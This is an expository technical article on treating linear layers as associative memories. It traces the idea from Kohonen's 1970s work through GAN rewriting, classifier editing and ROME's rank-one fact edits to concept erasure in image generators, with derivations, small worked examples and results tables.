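# Cross-attention projections as linear associative memories: from ROME and MEMIT to concept erasure in image generators

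## How language models and image generators use linear layers

A linear layer in a neural network multiplies an input vector by a matrix of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights through many small corrections, and the usual way to change a finished model's behavior is to train it further. A line of work dating back to 1972 suggests a shortcut. It treats the matrix as a *linear associative memory*, a store of pairs in which multiplying the matrix by the first member of a pair, the *memory key*, gives roughly the second, the *memory value*. If a trained matrix works this way, a formula can give the weights needed to change one pair, and the rest of the model can stay as it is.

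Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to rewrite single facts in a language model, for instance so that it would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and its successor MEMIT writes thousands of facts at once. In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) applied the idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their method, TIME, can turn roses blue in pictures whose prompts mention no colour. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, then used the same kind of formula for *concept erasure*, which means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a given style, object, person or kind of content.

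Most of the practical interest is in erasing concepts from image generators, which copy the styles of living artists and produce nude and violent pictures. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the obvious remedies are weak. Retraining on cleaned data is expensive and can have odd side effects. Any user can switch off a filter on the finished pictures once the model's code and weights are public. A change to the weights is harder to get around.

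### Least squares, rank and second moments

A linear layer computes $y = Wx$. Suppose it should return the vector $v_i$ for each input $k_i$. The *squared error* on one pair, $\|Wk_i - v_i\|^2$, is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $Wk_i$ and $v_i$. *Least squares* means choosing the $W$ that minimizes the total squared error over all pairs. Because the error is a quadratic function of the weights, setting its derivative to zero gives linear equations. Their solution is a formula (a "closed form") that a computer can evaluate once, without a training loop. If the inputs $k_i$ don't cover every direction of the input space, many matrices fit equally well, and choosing one requires a further preference, such as staying close to the old weights.

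The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. A matrix of rank one is a column vector times a row vector, $ab^\top$, and adding it to $W$ has a very limited effect:

$$(W + ab^\top)x = Wx + a\,(b^\top x).$$

The added term depends on the input only through the number $b^\top x$. An input at right angles to $b$ gives the same output as before, and every other input has a multiple of $a$ added to its output. This change to the layer is the *rank-one update* in ROME's name.

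The *second-moment matrix* is the sum, or the average, of each memory key times its own transpose, $C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$. It shows which input directions a layer uses. For a direction $u$ of length one, $u^\top C u$ equals the sum of the squared components of the inputs along $u$, so it is large if inputs often point along $u$ and zero if no input has a component along it. Papers in this field often call $C$ a covariance, although a true covariance subtracts the mean first. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by running GPT over Wikipedia articles and collecting 100,000 vectors at the layer they mean to edit, from all kinds of words, not only names. An editor can use $C$ to push a change toward directions that ordinary text seldom occupies.

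### The MLP block of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its hidden state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer is a stack of layers. In the GPT family, each layer adds to every hidden state the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (the *MLP block*), which works on each token's vector separately.

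The block expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size:

$$m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x).$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state after the attention step and a rescaling. In the original transformer, $W_{fc}$ maps 512 numbers to 2,048 and $W_{proj}$ maps them back to 512. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still describes this fourfold expansion as typical. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The simplest version, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero, so only some entries of the middle vector stay active. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the expansion would gain nothing. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined a 16-layer model in which a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096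 middle entries.

The MLP blocks hold most of a transformer's weights. If a hidden state has $d$ entries, each of the two MLP matrices has $4d^2$ weights, for a total of $8d^2$ per layer, compared with $4d^2$ for attention.

ROME edits $W_{proj}$, the second matrix, in one layer near the middle of the stack. It treats $W_{proj}$ as a memory whose key is the middle vector $\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$ and whose value is the block's output $m$. Because the first matrix does not change, the keys in that layer stay the same and only the values they retrieve change. Geva and colleagues had already treated the block as a memory, with a separate key and value for each entry of the middle vector. Meng and colleagues instead use the whole middle vector as the key and a single matrix as the store.

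### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to existing pictures, and the network learns to predict the added noise. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and removes part of the noise it predicts. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the usual number of steps at 25 to 1,000. The network uses the same weights at every step and receives the step number as an extra input.

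Denoising full-size pictures is slow, and the main contribution of Rombach and colleagues was to denoise compressed ones instead. A separate network, an autoencoder, learns to shrink a picture into a smaller grid of numbers (the *latent*) and to restore it with little visible loss. All the denoising happens on the small grid, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the final grid into a picture in a single pass. Stable Diffusion works this way.

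A transformer called the *text encoder* turns the prompt's tokens into a sequence of vectors. The vector for token $i$, written $c_i$, is called a *text embedding* and already depends partly on the other tokens. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on about 400 million captioned pictures to bring each caption's vector closer to its picture's vector (Lu, *Generative Models*, 2026). The encoder runs once per prompt and has about 123 million parameters, compared with 860 million in the denoising network (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026).

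The denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the latent at successively coarser resolutions and then brings it back to its original resolution. At several of these resolutions, the network has layers that add information from the text to the image being generated.

### Cross-attention

Vaswani and colleagues define attention as a function that takes a *query* and a set of key-value pairs and returns a weighted sum of the values, where each weight depends on how well the query matches the corresponding key. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In an image generator's *cross-attention*, the queries come from the image, and the keys and values from the text.

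For each token the layer computes an *attention key* and an *attention value*,

$$k_i = W_K c_i, \qquad v_i = W_V c_i,$$

and for each position $j$ in the latent it computes a query $q_j$ from the image features there, with a third matrix $W_Q$. The weight that position $j$ gives to token $i$, and the resulting output, are

$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_j^\top k_l/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\,v_i,$$

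where $m$ is now the length of an attention key. The first formula is the softmax. It makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one over the tokens. The division by $\sqrt{m}$ is housekeeping: dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would hand nearly all the weight to one token and stall the training.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens with scores (scaled dot products) of 2 and 0 at some position. Their attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If an edit to $W_K$ raises the second score to 2, both weights become 0.5, and the first token loses nearly half of its influence even though its attention key has not changed. An edit to $W_V$ has a simpler effect, because with the attention weights held fixed, the output changes in proportion to the change in the attention value.

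In *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*, Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) describe this division as a "Where" pathway for the attention keys, which govern layout, and a "What" pathway for the attention values, which govern appearance. This is a good first approximation, but it is strictly true only within a single layer, because changing an attention value alters the image features from which later layers compute their queries.

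Real models run several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own smaller projection matrices. This doesn't affect the derivations that follow, because the heads' key matrices can be stacked into one tall $W_K$ that acts on the same text embeddings, and the squared error is a sum over its rows.

$W_K$ and $W_V$ are convenient to edit because their only input is text embeddings. The products $W_K c_i$ and $W_V c_i$ don't depend on the latent or the step number, so for a given prompt every attention key and value stays the same throughout denoising. The queries change as the picture takes shape, and so do the attention weights and outputs. To alter how the generator treats a word, an editor can therefore set a target for the word's attention key and value once, without running the diffusion process. Orgad and colleagues give this independence as their reason for editing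 these *cross-attention projections*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices make up only 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) count 19 million such parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

The description above applies to generators built on a U-Net, but many newer generators use other designs. In a multimodal diffusion transformer, the design of Stable Diffusion 3, text and image vectors form a single sequence and attend to each other. The text vectors therefore change as they pass through the network and pick up information about the unfinished picture, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that Flux, a widely used model with this kind of joint attention,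 has no separate cross-attention layer to edit, and *Z-Erase* (2026) reports the same of the generator Z-Image. The closed-form edits would have to be redesigned to work on such models.

### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

The vocabulary now has a collision in it. Attention has keys and values, and so does a matrix that one reads as a memory, and they are different things. Meng and colleagues warn in a footnote that their keys and values are unrelated to those of self-attention. Tewel and colleagues, who apply ROME's update to cross-attention and so need both senses at once, rename the memory's pair "target-input" and "target-output". To make matters worse, the original transformer paper at one point writes "memory keys and values" for what are here attention keys and attention values. The following usage keeps them apart:

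| Matrix | Memory key (its input) | Memory value (its output) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{proj}$ in an MLP block | middle vector $\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)$ | block output $m$ |
| $W_K$ in cross-attention | text embedding $c_i$ | attention key $W_K c_i$ |
| $W_V$ in cross-attention | text embedding $c_i$ | attention value $W_V c_i$ |

In cross-attention, then, the memory key is the text embedding for both matrices, and an attention key is a memory *value*.

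### What licenses the reading

Any matrix $W$ "stores" the pairs $(k_i, v_i)$ without error if each $v_i$ is defined as $Wk_i$, even if the entries of $W$ are random. ROME's derivation assumes that $W$ is already the least-squares solution for some earlier set of pairs. This assumption holds automatically for pairs defined this way, so it need not be a claim about what training achieved. The derivation then protects the layer's current behaviour on a sample of inputs, whatever that behaviour is.

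*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) gives a stronger reason to call a linear layer a memory, provided the layer was trained by gradient descent. Each plain gradient step adds to the matrix the product of an error signal and the input that produced it. The trained layer therefore equals its starting matrix plus a long sum of these products, and its response to a new input depends on how closely that input resembles each training input. This makes the layer a memory in a fairly literal sense, but it stores error signals sent back from the rest of the network. Nothing in the algebra makes any one of those signals correspond to a fact such as "roses are red" or to a particular painter's style.

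Editing methods need more than a linear matrix. The matrix's inputs for a fact or style must lie along a few directions that other concepts mostly do not share, and the model's text or image must depend on the matrix's output for those inputs. Linearity guarantees neither condition. What, then, justifies treating these matrices as memories of facts and concepts? If the justification is only partial, do the edits fail, change related facts and concepts, or succeed for some other reason?

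## The matrix as a memory, and the first edits to an image generator (1972 to 2021)

Around 1970, engineers were proposing optical holograms as a way to search records by content, so that a fragment of a record, or something stored with it, would retrieve the whole. *Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) described a network of simple elements that could do this without optics. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) wanted to explain how one group of neurons could learn to evoke a particular pattern of activity in another. Kohonen and Anderson arrived at the same rule independently.

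### Outer products and crosstalk

To store a memory key $k_i$ with its memory value $v_i$, the rule adds the matrix $v_i k_i^\top$ to whatever the memory already holds. After several pairs the memory is

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top.$$

In Anderson's network, each entry of $W$ is the strength of one connection between two neurons, and storing a pair changes that strength by the product of the two neurons' activities. The rule is local because updating a connection requires no information about the rest of the network. The changes from all the pairs add up in the same entries, so no pair is stored separately.

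Multiplying by one of the memory keys, $k_j$, reads the memory:

$$Wk_j = v_j\,\|k_j\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} v_i\,(k_i^\top k_j).$$

If the memory keys are orthonormal (each has length one and is at right angles to all the others), the sum on the right vanishes and the memory returns exactly $v_j$. An $N$-dimensional space has room for only $N$ such vectors, so an exact memory of this kind holds at most $N$ pairs. If the memory keys overlap, the other stored values leak into the output in proportion to the overlap. Kohonen called this leakage *crosstalk*.

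A very small case shows it. Take two memory keys, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and pair each with itself. The sum of outer products is

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

For $(1,0)$ this matrix returns $(2,1)$, which is the right answer plus a full copy of the other stored vector.

How much this matters in a large network depends on whether the task is recognition or recall. Anderson assumed random, uncorrelated patterns and worked out the noise for two groups of $N$ neurons, with $M$ connections into each receiving neuron and $K$ stored pairs. If the network only has to recognize whether a pattern was stored, the ratio of signal power to noise power is $MN/K$. With a thousand fully connected neurons in each group and 10,000 stored pairs, that ratio is 100, which is comfortably high. For recalling the whole associated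 pattern, Anderson's formulas give a ratio of only $M/K$, so in the same network the noise would have ten times the power of the pattern.

Kohonen found that the scheme also works when many of the matrix's elements are missing. He stored two patterns on a grid of 140 points using 4,000 randomly placed memory elements instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. Partial patterns still recalled most of the originals.

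Anderson's figures depend on the patterns being uncorrelated, but the inputs to a layer of a trained network are correlated. The vectors for two church towers resemble each other, and both have something in common with the vectors for other buildings, so a sum of outer products would work poorly as a memory for such inputs.

### The least-squares memory

Kohonen (1973), writing with Matti Ruohonen, replaced the sum with a better matrix. Put the memory keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the memory values as the columns of $V$, and look for the $W$ that minimizes the total squared error $\|V-WK\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the *normal equation*,

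$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

Here $KK^\top$ is the second-moment matrix $C$. The solution is $W = VK^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If $C$ has an ordinary inverse, then $K^+ = K^\top C^{-1}$ and the memory is

$$W = (VK^\top)\,C^{-1}.$$

The bracket is the 1972 sum of outer products. The factor $C^{-1}$ corrects it for the overlap among the memory keys. In the small case above, $VK^\top$ and $C$ are both $\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$, so $VK^\top C^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, which correctly returns each vector unchanged.

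Kohonen and Ruohonen proved that recall is exact whenever the memory keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so the keys no longer need to be at right angles. With more memory keys than dimensions, some error generally remains, but no other matrix has a smaller total error. Kohonen and Ruohonen also pointed out that storing pairs in this kind of memory is the same calculation as linear regression, which here means fitting a linear prediction of the values from the keys.

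### Changing one stored pair

Kohonen's formula builds a memory from a complete list of pairs. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, only the finished matrix. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, therefore asked how an existing matrix $W_0$ should change when a single memory key $k_*$ is to return a new value $v_*$. Their answer is a least-squares problem with a condition attached:

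$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \|V - WK\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W k_* = v_*.$$

The new pair must hold exactly, and subject to that, the error on the old pairs should be as small as possible.

Lagrange's method turns this into an equation without a side condition. Introduce one multiplier for each entry of the output, collect them in a vector $\Lambda$, and form

$$\tfrac12\|V-WK\|^2 - \Lambda^\top (Wk_* - v_*).$$

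The derivative with respect to $W$ is $(WK-V)K^\top - \Lambda k_*^\top$. Setting it to zero gives

$$W_1 KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

The old matrix satisfies the normal equation, so $W_0KK^\top$ can stand in for $VK^\top$. The old values then disappear from the problem, which is what makes the method usable on a network whose stored pairs nobody has listed. With $C = KK^\top$,

$$(W_1 - W_0)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,$$

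where the last step uses the symmetry of $C$. The change is a rank-one update. Inserting it into the condition $W_1k_*=v_*$ fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The numerator is the gap between the desired output and the current one. The denominator is a single number that scales the correction to close the gap exactly.

The row vector $C^{-1}k_*$ determines which inputs the edit affects, and it doesn't depend on $v_*$. On their project page, Bau and colleagues compare it to one line of memory that a user can overwrite with anything. $C$ usually includes $k_*$ itself, with its outdated value, but this doesn't affect which matrix is chosen. The condition fixes what $W_1$ returns for $k_*$, so the error on the outdated pair is the same for every permitted matrix.

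### What the inverse of C does

The edit changes the output for any other input $x$ by $\Lambda\,(k_*^\top C^{-1}x)$. Without $C^{-1}$, the change would be proportional to the dot product $k_*^\top x$, so the edit would also alter the output for every input that resembles $k_*$.

The matrix $C$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and it multiplies any vector along one of them by a number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is large in directions where the layer's inputs often point. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ divides its component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue. This shrinks the components that $k_*$ shares with many other inputs relative to its unusual ones.

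In a review of distributed memories, Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981) split a new input into a linear combination of the stored patterns and a remainder orthogonal to all of them, which they called the *novelty* of the input. If the memory keys are linearly independent and span the whole space, $C^{-1}k_*$ points exactly along the novelty of $k_*$ relative to the other memory keys, so the edit leaves all the other pairs unchanged.

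The two vectors used earlier make a complete example. Let $W_0$ be the $2\times2$ identity matrix, so that it returns $(1,0)$ for $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ for $(1,1)$. The edit is that $(1,1)$ should return $(0,1)$. Then

$$C=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $(0,1)$ is what remains of $(1,1)$ after removing its component along $(1,0)$. The gap $v_*-W_0k_*$ is $(-1,0)$ and the denominator is 1, so

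$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}-1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix returns $(0,1)$ for $(1,1)$, as required, and still returns $(1,0)$ for $(1,0)$.

Now replace $C$ by the identity, as though the layer used all directions equally. The row vector becomes $(1,1)$, the denominator becomes 2, and the new matrix is

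$$\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

It makes the requested change just as exactly, but for $(1,0)$ it now returns $(0.5,0)$. Half of that stored value has gone.

However, the update that uses $C$ changes the matrix more than the one that uses the identity. Its squared entries sum to 1, compared with 0.5. It also moves the disturbance to inputs missing from the sample. For example, $(0,1)$ is not among the stored inputs, and the matrix edited with $C$ returns $(-1,1)$ for it, whereas the cruder edit returns $(-0.5,1)$. So $C$ protects the inputs used to compute it, and an unrepresentative sample would protect the wrong ones.

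The protection also depends on having a direction that the stored keys use little. Suppose that $(0,1)$ was also a stored memory key. Then $C=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}$, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the edit coincides with the crude one, so $(1,0)$ returns $(0.5,0)$ again. No edit can now change the output for $k_*$ without changing the output for $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. The same problem arises in real layers, which have a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions and a practically unlimited supply of inputs. The formula still minimizes the total squared damage, but the minimum may not be small. Its size depends on how unevenly the layer uses its input space, which has to be measured in each network.

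In *Rewriting Generative Networks*, a talk on the method, Bau (2020) assumed that a layer's job is to recall values with minimal error, which implies that its weights satisfy the least-squares equation. This is a bold hypothesis about trained networks, and the method's derivation, like ROME's, doesn't need it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training built an optimal memory.

### From a matrix to a convolutional layer

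Bau and colleagues edited generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. A GAN turns a random vector into a picture in one pass. It is trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The study used StyleGAN v2, with 30 million parameters, and the older Progressive GAN, with 18.3 million. Each trained copy produced one kind of picture, such as churches, horses, faces or kitchens, and none took a text prompt.

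Between layers, such a network represents the picture as a grid of feature vectors. Textbooks usually describe a convolutional layer as a filter that computes each output position from a small neighbourhood of inputs. Bau and colleagues instead described what each input location contributes to the outputs around it. One layer in their account uses a $3\times3$ filter to turn the 512 numbers at each location into 256, so its weights fit into a matrix with 512 columns and $256\times3\times3=2{,}304$ rows. That matrix maps the vector at a single location, the memory key, to a $3\times3$ patch of output features, the memory value. The layer then adds up the overlapping patches, which is the same arithmetic as in the textbook description.

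The group tested whether individual patches of features are meaningful on their own. They rendered patches with all surrounding features set to zero and compared the results with patches of the same size from the full computation. In the feature maps of layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN v2, and from layer 4 onwards in Progressive GAN, an isolated patch usually still drew the same object. They also found that one memory key tended to match similar places in many different pictures. In those layers, at least, interpreting the matrix as a memory describes the network's behavior as well as its algebra.

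The formula for $\Lambda$ did not survive the move to a real layer. After the matrix multiplication come a bias, a ReLU, a normalization and, in StyleGAN, a rescaling controlled by the random vector, so no closed-form solution exists. Bau and colleagues kept the row vector $d = C^{-1}k_*$ and found the column vector by gradient descent:

$$\Lambda_1=\arg\min_\Lambda\|v_*-f(k_*;\,W_0+\Lambda d^\top)\|,$$

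where $f$ is the whole layer with its nonlinear steps. Their reason for keeping $d$ was that the nonlinear steps follow the matrix. They transform its outputs, while $d$ concerns only its inputs. Bau (2021), in his doctoral thesis, adds that the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of generated features, gathered ahead of time, serves as the estimate of $C$. The earliest edits of this family thus did involve a training loop, a short one of about 2,000 steps that took some eight seconds on one graphics card. Least squares told the optimizer where it was allowed to move.

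A user specified the edit by hand. To put hats on horses, the user selected a rider's helmet with a brush in one generated picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and then marked the heads of a few more horses. The copied features became the memory value, and the features under the pasted helmet became the memory keys. The marked heads determined $d$, and therefore how far the edit would spread. When an object covered many locations, the method started with several directions $C^{-1}k$ and kept the few that best separated the marked regions from ordinary features. After the edit, the model drew hats on horses of various shapes, sizes and poses, although the training pictures contained no horses with hats.

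The edit spreads to new horses because similar inputs have a nonzero product with $d$, which is also why the memories of 1972 suffered from crosstalk. This spread is generalization when the inputs belong to the same concept and damage when they don't. The matrix multiplication is the same in both cases, so $d$ has to be chosen to separate the concept's inputs from the others.

### Smiles, spires and trees

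Bau and colleagues measured edits that made a face generator produce open-mouth smiles and a church generator replace domes with spires or trees. They generated 10,000 pictures for each edit and used other networks to count smiling faces or altered dome pixels. To measure side effects, they used LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two pictures where zero means no difference, on the parts that should not have changed.

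| Method | Smiling faces | Change elsewhere | Dome pixels turned to spire | Change elsewhere | Dome pixels turned to tree | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.4% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.8% | 0.40 | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| One layer, any direction | 90.9% | 0.30 | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Copying pixels between aligned pictures | 94.8% | 0.32 | 70.0% | 0.08 | 46.4% | 0.09 |
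| One layer, restricted directions | 84.4% | 0.04 | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |

The two single-layer methods edit the same matrix towards the same target, but only one restricts the directions of the edit. The restriction reduces changes elsewhere in the picture by a factor of seven or more. It also makes the intended change more frequent in the dome edits, which suggests that the unrestricted version overfits its few examples. However, the restricted edit raises the share of smiling faces by only six points, less than any other method in the table.

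Human judges compared pairs of pictures for realism. They preferred the unrestricted single-layer edit in only 6.8% of the smile comparisons and 38.1% of the spire comparisons. They were about evenly split between the restricted smile edit and the unmodified model, but they preferred the original churches to those with new spires 63.8% of the time.

The direction $C^{-1}k_*$ doesn't fully account for the results in the table. They come from projected gradient descent, which lets the weights move freely for ten steps and then projects them back onto the permitted directions. Optimizing $\Lambda$ directly within the same directions gave a change elsewhere of 0.14 for smiles and 0.10 for spires. That is much better than no restriction but clearly worse than the 0.04 and 0.02 from projected gradient descent, so the optimizer contributes as well. The comparisons show that restricting the directions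 helps a great deal, but they don't isolate how much of the help comes from $C^{-1}$, because they lack the control that the $2\times2$ example calls for, an edit along $k_*$ itself with the identity in place of $C$. The phrase "one rule" is also imprecise, since the tree edit had rank one but the spire edit had rank ten.

### Erasing watermarks

The church generator occasionally produced watermark-like text across the middle or bottom of a picture, which it had learned from training pictures that included stock photographs. Removing the text was an early case of erasure by this method, two years before ROME edited a language model.

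The rival technique was GAN Dissection, from an earlier study by Bau and others, which looks for the individual feature channels that respond most strongly to an object and sets them to zero. The group marked the text in ten generated pictures and ranked the channels by how closely they followed it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 pictures:

| Edit | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
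|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 channels set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 channels set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 channels to zero still left some text and began to distort the churches. The rank-one update used the ten marked pictures for its direction and, for its target, a single picture from which zeroing 30 channels had removed the watermark cleanly. The update worked better than zeroing those 30 channels, even though its target came from that method. A likely explanation is that the watermark occupied a direction spread across many channels, each of which also served other purposes. A weighted combination of channels can isolate such a direction, which isn't possible by zeroing whole channels.

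The table counts only the text, and Bau and colleagues rely on example images to support their claim that the rest of each picture survived. Some of their other removals were less clean. A rank-three edit removed glasses from faces, but on some it left the side pieces and the refraction from the missing lenses. The setting also made the edits easier to sustain, because a user of this generator can only draw another random vector and can't try to bring the watermark back by asking for it in other words.

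### Inverting a lighting rule

One experiment reversed a relation that a model had learned between two parts of a picture. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to the wall made bright reflections appear on shiny tabletops, and removing it made them fade. Bau and colleagues generated 15 scenes, each with and without windows, and a user marked the areas of reflected light. They then optimized a rank-one change to a single layer so that tabletops would be dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. They tried every layer and chose the sixth, which gave the lowest error. In the edited model, adding a window dimmed the reflections.

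This is limited evidence for the memory view. The result consists of example pictures, without a count or a baseline. The optimizer found the direction of the change, rather than taking it from $C^{-1}k_*$, and every ten steps a singular value decomposition reduced the change to its best approximation of a chosen rank. The experiment shows that a single direction in a single layer can carry a fairly abstract regularity, but not that the key statistics would have located that direction. In his talk, Bau gave doors in the sky above a rooftop as an example of a request that was harder to satisfy.

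### The same update in image classifiers

A mediocre edit can be harder to notice in an image generator than in a classifier, because most odd pictures have no right answer to check them against. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied the rank-one update to photograph classifiers. The direction of the edit is reversed in a sense, because the memory key comes from the unfamiliar version of a thing and the memory value from the familiar version, so the network treats the unfamiliar one as if it were ordinary.

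Their first case was vehicles on snowy roads, which a standard classifier often mislabels. They took one photograph of a police van, pasted a snow texture over the road, and edited one layer so that the snowy patch produced the same features as the plain road. The edited classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning one layer or many on the same example brought no improvement. The edit could have made the classifier ignore snow where it is a useful cue, as in pictures of skis. On 246 test photographs containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer pictures classified correctly.

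The other case involved CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion later used. A slip of paper reading "iPod", stuck to a household object, made CLIP classify the object as an iPod. An edit that mapped the written word to a blank patch, again from one example, corrected every such error in the test set. Fine-tuning could also correct many of them, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it tended to damage the model elsewhere, for instance lowering its accuracy on photographs of actual iPods.

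Santurkar and colleagues then automated the procedure, using segmentation networks to find a concept in many photographs and style transfer to alter it, for example by making wheels look wooden. Editing with three examples from one class often removed more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning on the same examples corrected errors in that class but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. They excluded any edit that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points.

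Bau and colleagues imposed the new memory values only where the concept appeared. In these tests, Santurkar and colleagues got better results by imposing targets over the whole image, including regions where the output was supposed to stay roughly the same. They suspect that these extra targets preserve the old associations. If so, the second moments in $C$ alone had not protected all the associations that mattered, and explicitly listing some outputs to keep helped.

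Bau and colleagues wrote at the end of their 2020 paper that they expected people to want to rewrite other kinds of model too, such as the language model GPT-3. ROME, which Bau also co-authored, applied the rank-one update to GPT models in 2022.

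## ROME: writing one fact into a language model (2022)

In the image-generator experiments, a user marked a horse's head with a brush, and the method used the marked features to determine where to edit. A user can't mark a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" inside a language model, so Meng and colleagues had to find which layer supplies the answer, and at which word of the prompt, before they could build a memory key and value. They had reason to suspect the MLP blocks because Geva and colleagues had already described them as memories.

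### One memory per neuron or one per matrix

The output of an MLP block is a weighted sum. Write $f_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{fc}$ and $p_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{proj}$. Then

$$W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,x)=\sum_i \sigma(f_i^\top x)\,p_i.$$

Each term corresponds to one entry of the middle vector, called a *neuron*. Geva and colleagues treat $f_i$ as a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and $p_i$ as the value the block adds to the hidden state when that pattern appears.

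To test this, they sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model. For each neuron they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows. So neurons do respond to recognizable patterns, but the students did not examine arbitrary directions in the same space for comparison, and those might have shown equally recognizable patterns.

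The evidence about the values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each $p_i$ into a ranking of possible next words and checked whether its top word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. In the lower ten layers, this almost never happened. In the upper layers, the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but still rare. In at least 68% of test cases, a layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons, so most predictions come from combinations of neurons.

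Meng and colleagues treat the whole middle vector as the memory key, rather than each neuron separately. The arithmetic is the same, but the two views suggest different edits. Changing one column $p_i$ is a rank-one update whose row vector is a coordinate axis, so it alters the output for every input that activates neuron $i$. ROME's row vector, $C^{-1}k_*$, weights all the neurons, so it can pick out one subject even if each neuron active for that subject is also active for many others. In the watermark experiment, the rank-one update had the same advantage over setting channels to zero.

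### Causal tracing

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which runs the same prompt through the model three times. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings, which obscured most of the information about the subject. In the restored run, they added the same noise but restored one recorded hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

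The *indirect effect* of that hidden state is the probability of the correct answer $o$ that it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o).$$

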